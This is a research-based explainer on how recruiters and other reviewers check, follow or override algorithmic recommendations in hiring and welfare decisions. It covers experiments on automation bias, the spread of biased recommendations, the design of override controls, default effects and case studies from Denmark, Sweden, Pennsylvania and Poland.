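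Suppose C = 0.2, so that the effort of checking five applications equals the value of one right decision. The recruiter then checks whenever the posterior is between 20% and 80%. Say the applicant with the career gap gets a signal of 0.3 on the model's scale, not the invented employer's. If a = 2, the posterior is 30%, so the recruiter opens her CV and finds the mistake. If a = 3, the same signal gives a posterior of 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, and the recruiter rejects her without reading her CV.

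To calculate the recruiter's overall error rate, let t be the signal at which the posterior equals C. Without checking, the recruiter rejects everyone below t and accepts everyone above 1 − t. A suitable applicant falls below t with probability t^a, and an unsuitable applicant falls above 1 − t with the same probability. The recruiter checks everyone in between and decides correctly, so the overall error rate is t^a. When a = 2, t is 0.2 and the error rate is 0.2², or 4%.

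| Precision (a) | Accuracy of software alone | Share of applications checked | Final accuracy | Final accuracy if checks are right only 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 1.5 | 64.6% | 89.9% | 98.6% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 96.0% | 87.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 25.9% | 96.3% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 5.7% | 98.8% | 97.9% |

The third and fourth columns assume that checks never fail. Final accuracy starts at 100%, because a recruiter with useless software checks everybody. It falls to a low of about 95.6% when a is near 2.35, then rises as the software becomes good enough to need little checking.

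The recruiter becomes less accurate but saves a lot of time. With 200 applications, the recruiter would check all 200 at a = 1, 120 at a = 2 and 52 at a = 3. They would make eight mistakes at a = 2 and about seven at a = 3. Most employers would accept about seven mistakes to have 148 fewer applications to read.

The recruiter in this model knows exactly how good the software is and stops checking when it is no longer worth the effort, so they aren't biased. But the effort of checking is the recruiter's, while much of the loss from not checking falls on wrongly rejected applicants. A recruiter who gave more weight to that loss would have a lower C and read more CVs.

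### If the recruiter can be wrong too

The model's most important assumption is that effort always yields the right answer. Without that assumption, useless software couldn't lead to perfect decisions. Dell’Acqua acknowledges that it is unrealistic and made it to keep the mathematics simple. If checks can fail, he says, the graph of final accuracy is shaped like a J instead of a U, so the best software does better than no software.

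In the example in the table's last column, a check produces the right answer 90% of the time, whatever the signal was. A check is worth 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7, so the recruiter checks only when the posterior is between 30% and 70%. Final accuracy dips from 90% to about 87%, then passes 90% again before *a* reaches 3.

Even with perfect checks, a recruiter in the model doesn't always do better with the less accurate of two tools. If half the applicants are suitable, a tool that is right 75% of the time has a = 2, and one that is right 85% of the time has a ≈ 2.74. When C = 0.1, the recruiter does slightly better with the 75% tool (99.0% against 98.4%). When C = 0.2, the results are almost identical. When C = 0.3, the recruiter does better with the 85% tool (92.9% against 91.0%). An employer would need to know how burdensome its recruiters find checking before it could draw any conclusion.

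Dell'Acqua also proves that recruiters who underestimate the software make better decisions, because they check more. This result also requires the checks to be perfect. If recruiters are less accurate than the software, ignoring it may replace good recommendations with worse judgements.

### Recruiters who knew how good their tool was

Dell'Acqua then ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. He hired them through a freelancing website at their usual rates, which averaged $40.25 an hour, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he could check every decision against a test result.

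He randomly assigned each recruiter either no tool or one that was right almost always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. Everyone reviewed four applications unaided, then eight more with their assigned tool, if any, and learned after each application whether they had been right. The results cover the remaining 32 applications, for which recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

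| | No tool | 75% tool | 85% tool | Near-perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy including confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Agreement with the tool | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

The figures for recruiters with a tool combine the no-tool average with that tool's estimated effect, except for agreement, where the figure is the estimate itself. On the second measure of accuracy, people score highest when they were right and extremely confident, and lowest when they were wrong and extremely confident.

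The main claim is that recruiters did better with the 75% tool than with the 85% tool. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On the measure that includes confidence, the difference was about 0.2 of a point and borderline significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further controls). The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the 75% tool improved recruiters' confidence-weighted judgements, but almost none that it led them to interview the right people more often.

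The result for time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with no tool. Those with the 85% tool spent about as long as those with no tool and clicked about as often. The weaker tool, or the description of it, seems to have made recruiters look harder. The 85% tool is unlikely to have made them less attentive than they would have been with no tool.

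Recruiters didn't follow the better tools blindly either. Those with the near-perfect tool overrode about 15% of its recommendations, although they knew it was right more than 99% of the time, so nearly all of those overrides must have been mistakes. Those with the 85% tool overrode about 26%. Based on the accuracy and agreement rates, roughly seven in ten of those overrides replaced a right recommendation with a wrong decision.

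The 53% agreement rate for the 75%-accurate tool looks suspicious. If recruiters agreed with the tool that rarely and were still right 75% of the time, they must have caught about 95% of its mistakes. That is hard to believe when recruiters working without a tool were right only 72% of the time. The calculation is rough because the published figures are adjusted for recruiters' characteristics, but the 53% needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

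Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same results. The 85% tool alone would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten percentage points. He concludes that the recruiters interfered too much and that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That is fair for this task, in which only mathematical ability mattered and recruiters could add little from their own experience. It applies less well to jobs where the employer also cares about things the software can't measure.

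Collins also points out that the instructions described the 85% tool as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the 75% tool as performing "well" and making "some" mistakes. This wording, as well as the accuracy figures, could have affected how hard people worked. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the difference in time.

Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the 75% tool mainly to experienced recruiters, the 72% who agreed that they had considerable experience. The tool raised their accuracy on the confidence-weighted measure by 0.29 of a point, compared with 0.12 for the others, but the second estimate is so imprecise that the true effects could easily be equal. Experienced recruiters also gained less from the near-perfect tool, making 10.9 percentage points more right decisions with it, compared with 16.8 for the others.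 This fits his explanation that experienced recruiters tend to rely on their own judgement.

The detailed results don't support the claim in his summary that recruiters with the 75% tool learned to work with it and improved. The tool raised the share of right decisions by 3.3 percentage points in the first 16 scored applications and by 3.1 points in the last 16.

The experiment has nonetheless become well known. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a later article from the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, where Dell'Acqua works, still cites the 2022 working paper and calls its results "clear and striking". That description is fair for the extra time recruiters spent with the weaker tool, but not for the quality of their decisions.

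### Trusting the expert and following the algorithm

Many of the recruiters in Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's experiment followed an algorithm's wrong advice, although as a group they trusted algorithmic advice less than a human expert's. This alone doesn't show whether they had stopped checking.

On a nine-point scale, recruiters rated their trust in the algorithm's advice at about 6.6 on average when it was right and 6.5 when it was wrong. Trust in the expert's advice was slightly higher, at about 7.1 and 6.9. But when the advice was wrong, 40% of those who got it from the expert put the weaker candidate first, compared with 55.4% of those who got it from the algorithm.

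Recruiters gave the algorithm's wrong advice a reliability rating of 6.5 out of nine, and they followed it. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux find this paradoxical because they take the rating to mean that recruiters considered the advice unreliable, but recruiters only trusted the algorithm a little less than the expert. They also rated wrong advice nearly the same as right advice, which suggests that many didn't notice it was wrong.

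These recruiters probably did read the CVs, because before choosing they had to answer questions that tested their attention and asked them to identify differences between the two candidates. The result is therefore a weak example of automation bias as a failure to check. The researchers are cautious about the cause, since many recruiters chose the weaker candidate without any advice, and some who received advice may have assumed that the algorithm had detected something they had missed.

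The same could happen to the applicant who scored 60. A recruiter might check her CV, see all twelve years of experience, and still reject her, concluding that there must be a good reason for the low score.

The more experienced of these recruiters were, if anything, more likely to follow the algorithm when it was wrong (p = 0.053), as were those who rated their own judgement above the algorithm's. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that experience of traditional recruitment may not carry over to algorithmic advice, since 63% of the participants had never used such a system and only 5% used one regularly. The result for experience is uncertain, but it runs against Dell'Acqua's finding that experienced recruiters were more independent, so an employer can't assume that its senior recruiters will catch the software's mistakes.

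## Do reviewers pass on a biased recommendation?

The wrong score of 60 was one mistake about one applicant. Suppose instead that the software undercounted the experience of everyone who had taken time off to raise children, and that most of them were women. The usual safeguard is a person who reviews the software's output and can override it. To filter out the discrimination, the reviewer would have to notice a pattern across many applicants, or judge each applicant well enough to correct the score without noticing the pattern. Research on whether reviewers manage this has produced conflicting results.

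### Three interviews for five candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, 528 online participants in the United States pretended to screen CVs for 16 occupations. Eight were well-paid jobs that the researchers call high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and eight were low-paid, low-status jobs, such as housekeeper. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview.

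Two of the candidates were white, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four were men with similar qualifications, and their names and membership of student or community organisations signalled their race. The fifth candidate's CV described experience for a different occupation, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In every remaining trial, white candidates got one or two of the three interviews.

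Each participant did this four times, the first time without AI. In the other three trials, which came in random order, a green tick or a red cross showed whether a simulated AI recommended each candidate. A neutral AI recommended one white and one non-white candidate. A severely biased AI recommended both members of one group and nobody else. A moderately biased AI favoured white candidates about as often as three real language models had in a simulation, or favoured non-white candidates at the same rate. After exclusions, 1,526 trials remained.

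The table shows how often the recommendations favoured white candidates and how often participants gave white candidates two of the three interviews. The figures for participants are estimates from a statistical model.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
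| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Tick only white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Tick only non-white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices didn't differ significantly from its own. When it was severely biased, they resisted slightly, but still favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time for high-status jobs. A few of the smaller shifts could be due to chance, including the fall from 41.4% to 22.7% for low-status jobs.

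The 90% figure makes the effect on candidates sound larger than it was, because at least one interview always went to a non-white candidate. Without AI, each of the four qualified candidates for a high-status job had about a 75% chance of an interview. When the AI ticked only the white candidates, their chance rose to 95% and the non-white candidates' chance fell to 55%, which is still a big difference between people with similar qualifications.

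### People who thought little of the advice

After the trials, participants rated the quality and importance of the recommendations. Those who rated the quality as poor still followed them. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they had been without AI.

Among participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant, severe bias that matched common stereotypes (favouring white candidates for high-status jobs and non-white candidates for low-status ones) changed choices by only 4 points on average. Severe bias that ran against the stereotypes changed them by 49.3 points. The researchers suggest that people recognise a familiar bias more easily. However, this analysis was exploratory, and each participant gave a single rating for all the recommendations they had seen,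 so a low rating may have reflected a different trial.

The researchers also tested whether an implicit association test would reduce stereotyped choices. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, such as white people and high status, and some employers use it in training on unconscious bias. Some participants took it before choosing candidates and others afterwards. Taking it first appeared to make choices less stereotyped by about 13 percentage points, but none of the pairwise comparisons was statistically significant.

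The timing of the test and the status of the job had a significant overall interaction (p = .006), but there was no sign that this effect depended on what the AI recommended (p = .62). If the test did anything, it seems to have made people's choices less stereotyped in general, which is weak support for using it to help reviewers resist biased advice. Participants' test scores didn't help predict their choices either.

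### Agreeing cost nothing

To make the candidates equal, the researchers had 40 other people rate eight work histories for each occupation, then used the four with the most similar ratings. They also removed employment dates, because the raters had relied on them. Each participant therefore saw four similar CVs, with ticks beside some of them, and could reasonably use the ticks to choose between equal candidates even if the advice deserved almost no weight.

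The experiment shows how a biased recommendation might lead people to discriminate between equally qualified candidates, but not that it would lead them to reject a better one. An employer with 200 applicants is likely to have many near-ties. If the software settles all of them in favour of one group, the other group loses interviews even though the employer never picks a weaker candidate.

Participants also had little chance of spotting the bias from a single list, because an AI that ticked two of the four qualified candidates at random would tick both white candidates one time in six.

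The trial without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference between that trial and the others. They are unlikely to explain the main result, because the neutral trials were mixed in with the biased ones and produced roughly equal choices, and biased recommendations moved participants in both directions.

It is harder to know whether recruiters would behave the same way, because the participants were members of the public. Their most common answer about hiring experience was "a small amount" (39.2%). In 15% of all trials, participants chose the candidate whose experience was for the wrong job, so some were probably not reading carefully. The researchers excluded those trials, but the same participants may have been careless in others.

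Participants could choose any candidate, including one marked with a red cross, without anyone's approval, so a missing override function can't explain the results.

### When some candidates are better

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, gave online workers a task with right answers. Each worker read eight short professional biographies and chose the four people who belonged to a particular occupation. The other four belonged to a similar occupation, so a worker might have to tell surgeons from physicians. Men and women were equally represented in both occupations.

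Some workers had no help, while others saw recommendations from a neural network, from a simpler model based on which words appeared in the biography, or from a random picker. The researchers told the second group they could override the recommendations. To measure bias, they subtracted the percentage of correct men chosen from the percentage of correct women chosen, so a negative number means workers chose a smaller percentage of the correct women.

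| Gender gap, in percentage points | Surgeon | Paralegal | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | −6 | +9* | +10* |
| Neural network alone | −7* | +11* | +3 |
| People with the neural network | −3 | +3 | +2 |
| Word-based model alone | −16* | +23* | +4 |
| People with the word-based model | −16* | +15* | +7 |

An asterisk marks a gap that differs significantly from zero.

People who used the word-based model reproduced its gap against female surgeons in full, while those who used the neural network showed no significant gap in any of the six occupations tested. Peng and colleagues describe the network itself as free of significant bias, but in their figures they mark three of its gaps as significant, including those for surgeons and paralegals. The people who saw the network's recommendations apparently made less biased choices than it did.

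That reduction is uncertain because the researchers tested whether each gap differed from zero, not whether the advice had changed it. Random recommendations also coincided with a significant 13-point gap against female surgeons, although the random picks themselves had no significant gap. Some of the differences in the table may therefore be noise.

The two models differed more clearly in how often workers accepted their mistakes. When the word-based model was wrong, workers agreed with it between 70% and 81% of the time, depending on the occupation. When the neural network was wrong, they agreed with it between 50% and 66% of the time, which was rarely distinguishable from their agreement with random picks.

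The researchers suggest that people found the simpler model's choices easier to understand, even though the screen showed no explanations. They checked whether that model's choices were just closer to the workers' own, and found that unaided workers agreed with the two models about equally often. But that check covered all of the models' choices, not just their mistakes, so the word-based model may still have made the kinds of mistakes that people find convincing.

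Workers were also more accurate with the word-based model. They found between 66% and 75% of the right people, compared with 61% to 70% with the neural network and 52% to 61% when working alone. An employer that chose software by how accurately people worked with it would have picked the model that passed on more bias.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The human resources staff chose whom to "hire" from 12 pairs of real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers. They earned more if the person they hired had done more sums. The bankers chose borrowers in a game and earned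 whatever the borrower repaid.

About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a model that used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the biased model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

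Neither model had much influence on individual decisions. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair model no more than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model completely.

Yet the discriminatory model changed whom the professionals chose. Those without AI favoured women, those with the fair model showed no gender preference, and those with the discriminatory model favoured men. The discriminatory model also shifted choices away from Italians.

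The Commission's public summaries emphasise different but compatible parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, whereas EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. If reviewers chose the man in 55% of 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, they would choose 550 men and 450 women. A reviewer who made only 12 of those choices would be unlikely to notice the imbalance.

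Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that professionals overrode the fair model to suit their own discriminatory preferences. The preferences participants stated before making any choices did predict whom they chose, but they did so just as strongly for people without AI. The fair model therefore seems to have left the influence of prejudice unchanged.

In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

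### Evidence from two companies

Two studies used records of real recruitment. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a CV database for people to contact about each vacancy. The software first shows them 100 recommended candidates, but they can skip these and start their own search. They cannot see candidates' names, photos or gender.

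The researchers took the chance that a woman in the database was contacted and divided it by the chance that a man was. A ratio of 1 means equal chances. For the software alone, they calculated what the ratio would have been if Jobindex had automatically contacted its top recommendations.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
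| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations, all contacts | 0.854 |
| Their contacts from the recommended list | 0.791 |
| Their contacts from their own later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters who used the recommendation list corrected part of its imbalance. Their choices from it were still less balanced than those of recruiters who skipped it, and the improvement came from the searches they did afterwards. Kaya and Bogers infer that looking at the recommendations improved the later searches.

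That inference is doubtful because the recruiters chose when to look at the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters looked at them and 0.699 overall, so the ratio for the other vacancies must have been roughly 0.68. The two sets of vacancies therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter chose anyone. The final difference between the two groups of recruiters was 0.041, so much of it may reflect the kinds of jobs involved.

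The ratios also compare the people contacted with everyone in the database, whether or not they suited the vacancy. If Jobindex had many vacancies for electricians, recruiters would contact more men even if they treated equally qualified men and women the same. The study is good evidence that human selection produced a more balanced list than the software would have alone, but weaker evidence about discrimination.

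*After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) compared traditional and algorithmic recruitment at a large Swedish food retailer as the company moved from one to the other. It found that algorithmic recruitment reduced diversity. The imbalance arose at the human stage, mainly because of how people and the algorithm interacted and not because the algorithm was biased.

Bursell described the process in Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*. Applicants, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs, answered questions about essential requirements and took a personality test, and some also took a problem-solving test. The algorithm used the results to make a list of qualified candidates. People with non-European-sounding names did as well as other applicants on the tests and made up a proportionate share of the list. Managers then rejected a disproportionate number of the candidates with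 these names. Women on the list got their proportionate share of interviews.

The same kind of managers had produced more diversity when they ran the whole process. The study doesn't show why, although Bursell told Nordic Labour Journal that recruiters may have their own ways of creating diversity in a traditional process. The company didn't assign applicants to the two processes at random, so other changes during the transition could also have contributed.

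### Why the results differ

The difficulty of the choice probably matters. Participants in *No Thoughts Just AI* had four minutes to separate nearly identical candidates, while the European professionals saw a short table of facts about two people who often differed in obvious ways. The recommendation was more useful to people who found no clear answer in their own reading. The researchers also cite earlier work finding that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a task is easy.

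Professional experience may have made the Europeans more independent, and they told interviewers they could judge individual cases better than software. But these studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of experience. The French recruiters in Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's experiment were also professionals, and many of them followed an algorithm's recommendation of the weaker candidate.

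Reviewers can also only respond to bias they notice. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found that people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. A general warning seems less effective, since the European professionals knew their model might discriminate and still shifted their choices toward its recommendations. They may have needed to see which recommendations were affected, or cared more about choosing the applicant who would earn them the most.

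Hiding names has mixed effects here. It might have prevented the Swedish managers from rejecting people with non-European-sounding names. At Jobindex it makes it harder for recruiters to favour men deliberately, but also harder to notice that the software favours men. Kaya and Bogers could detect the imbalance because they had data on thousands of vacancies and had worked out most candidates' gender from their records or first names.

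Finally, some reviewers were freer than others to ignore the software. Jobindex's recruiters could skip the recommendations, and participants in the three experiments could choose any candidate on the screen. The Swedish managers received a list from which the algorithm had already removed people. The recruiter in the invented example can read the CV of the woman who scored 60 and decide that she deserves an interview, but the candidate will still get a rejection email on the seventh day unless the recruiter can stop it.

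## What an override function is and what its absence does

An override function is a control in the software, together with the permission to use it, that lets a reviewer's decision take effect even when it differs from the software's output. Suppose the recruiter reads the CV of the woman who scored 60, notices the nine years of experience that the software missed, and rates her 80. The way the employer has set up this control determines whether the new rating prevents her automatic rejection.

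### What the control has to do

A recruiter needs permission to use the override function. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as requiring a person with both the competence and the authority to change the output. An employer can easily separate the two by giving the right to change applicants' records to an administrator who never reads CVs, and not to the recruiter who does.

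The effect of an override also depends on what the control changes. If the recruiter corrects a candidate's score from 60 to 80, the candidate clears the cut-off of 70 and the software should cancel her rejection. But the rejection may still go out if the software put her on the rejection list when she applied and never rechecked her score. If the recruiter can change only her rank, for instance by pinning her to the top of the list, colleagues will read her CV sooner, but her score is still 60 and the rejection still goes out. Changing her status to "interview" stops the rejection but leaves the 60 beside her name, where it may anchor the hiring manager who interviews her.

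Before the seventh day, a recruiter only has to cancel the scheduled rejection to override it, which JOIN allows. After that, the recruiter would have to reopen the application, write to the candidate to withdraw the rejection, and hope that she hasn't accepted another job.

Friction is the time, clicks, written reasons or approvals that a choice requires from the reviewer. The difference in friction between accepting a score and overriding it matters most. Requiring a written reason for every decision takes the recruiter the same time either way, while requiring one only for overrides makes accepting the score easier.

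Later stages of recruitment have to apply the override too. If the hiring manager asks for the twenty highest scores and the software uses the original ones, it excludes the applicant a second time.

A log of who changed what, and why, lets an employer discover that recruiters keep correcting the same mistake, such as the software misreading career gaps. It also shows managers which recruiters disagree with the software, which may make recruiters less willing to disagree.

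### Four ways an override can be missing

Some hiring software has no override control. A recruiter can read a candidate's CV and rate her 80, but has no button to stop the software from rejecting her. The recruiter could phone the candidate and invite her anyway, but an employer cannot count on that workaround.

Some software has a working override control, but it is on a candidate page that the recruiter never opens. If the software hides everyone who scored under 70, the recruiter never sees those candidates' names. Even without a filter, a candidate ranked 90th can go unseen. At three minutes per CV, a recruiter working down the list would need four and a half hours to get through hers. A recruiter who spends half an hour on the vacancy on each of five working days reads only 50 CVs before the rejections go out.

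An override control can also take far more effort to use than agreeing with the score. If the recruiter can stop a rejection only by writing a justification and getting the head of department to approve it, while rejecting the applicant takes no effort, the recruiter may decide that one applicant out of 200 isn't worth the trouble.

The software may record a recruiter's change to a score without using it in the decision. For example, a recruiter changes a 60 to an 80 and the screen shows 80, but the timer that sends rejections still uses the original score, so the candidate is rejected. This isn't strictly an override, because the change never takes effect, but the recruiter will think it was.

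| Problem | What the recruiter can do for her | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| No control exists | Rate her 80, but not stop the rejection | No override |
| She never appears on screen | Nothing | No override |
| The control costs too much | Stop the rejection, with a written case and an approval | Probably no override |
| The change has no effect | Enter a new score | An override |

The applicant gets the same email in every case, assuming the recruiter gives up on the burdensome control. Only one problem in the table reliably produces a recorded override, and she is no better off in that case than in the others. An employer that judged its review process by the number of overrides could easily misread these results. A count of zero might mean that the software was always right, or that recruiters couldn't act on its mistakes.

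### Right judgement, wrong result

Anchoring changes what the recruiter thinks of the applicant. A default action, here the automatic rejection, can decide what happens to her even without changing the recruiter's opinion. A recruiter who rates her 80 and still lets the rejection go out isn't anchored.

Effort and fear of blame can both produce this result. As in Dell'Acqua's model, give the recruiter a payoff of 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the probability, in the recruiter's own judgement after reading the CV, that she deserves an interview. Let k be the extra effort of an override, and b the extra blame that the recruiter expects for an override that turns out badly. The expected payoffs are:

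- for leaving the rejection in place, 1 − p
- for overriding it, p − k − b × (1 − p)

The recruiter overrides when the second is larger, which happens when:

p > (1 + k + b) ÷ (2 + b)

| Effort (k) | Blame (b) | How sure the recruiter must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 60% |
| 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 87% |

If overriding a rejection takes an effort of 0.2, a recruiter who is 70% sure that the candidate deserves an interview will override it. If the recruiter also expects to be blamed for a bad override, a recruiter who is equally sure will leave the rejection in place. These numbers are invented, but recruiters probably are blamed more for overriding the software than for following it. The hiring manager will want to know who let the candidate through if she interviews badly, whereas nobody finds out how she would have done if the rejection stands.

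A default can also work as implied advice. The recruiter may assume that the employer had a good reason for choosing a cut-off of 70 and become less confident in the candidate, which lowers p itself. This loss of confidence can be sensible or excessive, like a response to the score, and it makes the effect of a default hard to distinguish from anchoring.

An experimenter could test whether a default changes hiring decisions through effort or blame, or by working as advice. Every recruiter would see the same CV and the same score of 60, and would rate the candidate before making any decision. Unless the recruiter acted, the software would reject the candidate in one group, invite her to an interview in another, and wait in the third. If the groups gave her similar ratings but different outcomes, effort or blame would be the likely cause. If the ratings differed too, the default probably worked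 as advice.

### How strong defaults are

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis that pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out arrangement, in which people got an option unless they declined it, with an opt-in one, in which they had to ask for it. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points in yes-or-no choices.

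The effect varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were significant in the expected direction, ten were not significant and two were significant in the opposite direction. Sampling error explained only about 2% of the variation.

To find out why, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how far each default worked through endorsement, ease and endowment (the sense that the default is already the status quo). Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Ease made no detectable difference, which is surprising if effort matters as much as the calculation above assumes, but few of the studies made switching hard. Real institutions sometimes do. For example, Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

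These findings do not apply directly to recruiters. The analysis covered consumer, environmental and health choices, whereas a recruiter decides about other people, as part of a job, many times a day. The analysis also left out comparisons between having a default and having to choose. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes a donation experiment that included both. In it, 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, 79% when they had to make an active choice, and only 42% when the default was not to donate. Nearly all the difference between the two defaults therefore came from the default against donating. For an employer, the useful comparison may be between automatic rejection and a screen on which the recruiter has to pick an outcome.

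*The Limits of Defaults* reports experiments in which defaults that favoured a desired behaviour had a bigger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. If that holds for recruiters, default actions will influence decisions most where there are too many applications to read, which is also where employers are most tempted to use them.

Publication bias could have inflated the average, because researchers and journals tend to publish studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, larger effects were missing. Researchers have since disputed the average effect of nudges, a broader group of techniques that includes defaults and reminders. A meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues put it at 0.43. Bakdash and Marusich, in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, argued that this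 was too high, probably because of publication bias. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) describes a reanalysis by Szászi and colleagues that reduced the average to roughly zero.

Those corrections cover all nudges, so they don't show that defaults have no effect. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that both the published and corrected averages are meaningless because the studies measured such different things. The same objection applies, less strongly, to the 27 points. They are decent evidence that defaults often matter, but a poor guide to how much a default will matter in any particular hiring system.

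All of these experiments also gave someone a choice, which automatic rejection doesn't require. If the recruiter never opens a rejected application, the rejection always stands, and no theory of decision-making is needed to explain it.

### A hotline with faulty scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a working override that took some extra effort to use. Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, software used administrative records about the family to give most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If its score for the risk that a child would end up in care was 18 or more, it labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could still decline to investigate, but this required a supervisor's approval, whereas investigating did not.

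A technical fault then created something close to an experiment with wrong scores. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software showed some scores that were too high or too low, though most were right or nearly right. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 calls, some from before the county introduced the software.

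Workers investigated 66% of the calls that the software labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They handled scores that were too low particularly well. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the rest. They were less successful with scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

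The workers needn't have noticed any mistakes to do this. They had heard the calls and could open the county's records, which still contained the right information. Someone who judged each call on that evidence would depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones. Similarly, a recruiter who reads the whole CV could rescue the applicant who scored 60 without working out what the software did to her career gap.

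The effect of the approval requirement is harder to determine. For calls that should have carried the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same proportion whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. The software can't have labelled those calls mandatory, so workers could have declined them without asking anyone. This suggests neither the label nor the approval requirement made much difference. Yet the investigation rate for calls that should have carried the label rose from 58% before the software was introduced to 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the software and expected some increase because overriding was harder than accepting the label. The two findings are difficult to reconcile, and no comparison group had the same scores without the approval rule.

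The researchers couldn't vary any other part of the system either. They think it helped that workers could still see the original records and had learned to screen calls before the score existed. A recruiter who sees a summary instead of a CV lacks the first advantage, and one who has only ever worked with scores lacks the second.

### Job centres where staff rarely disagreed

In Poland, too, job centre staff could change the software's result but almost never did. Between 2014 and 2019, the software sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the software used 24 pieces of information, some from registration and the rest from an interview in which a clerk matched the person's answers to options on a list. About 30% of people were placed in the third profile, for which job centres offered little in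 practice.

Polish job centres were legally responsible for deciding each person's profile. The statute, as quoted in a judgment by Poland's constitutional court (Trybunał Konstytucyjny), required them to set it promptly after registration, according to the person's needs. Clerks could accept or refuse the computer's result. Early statistics cited by AlgorithmWatch show that they changed it in just under 1% of cases. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts corrections at under 4%.

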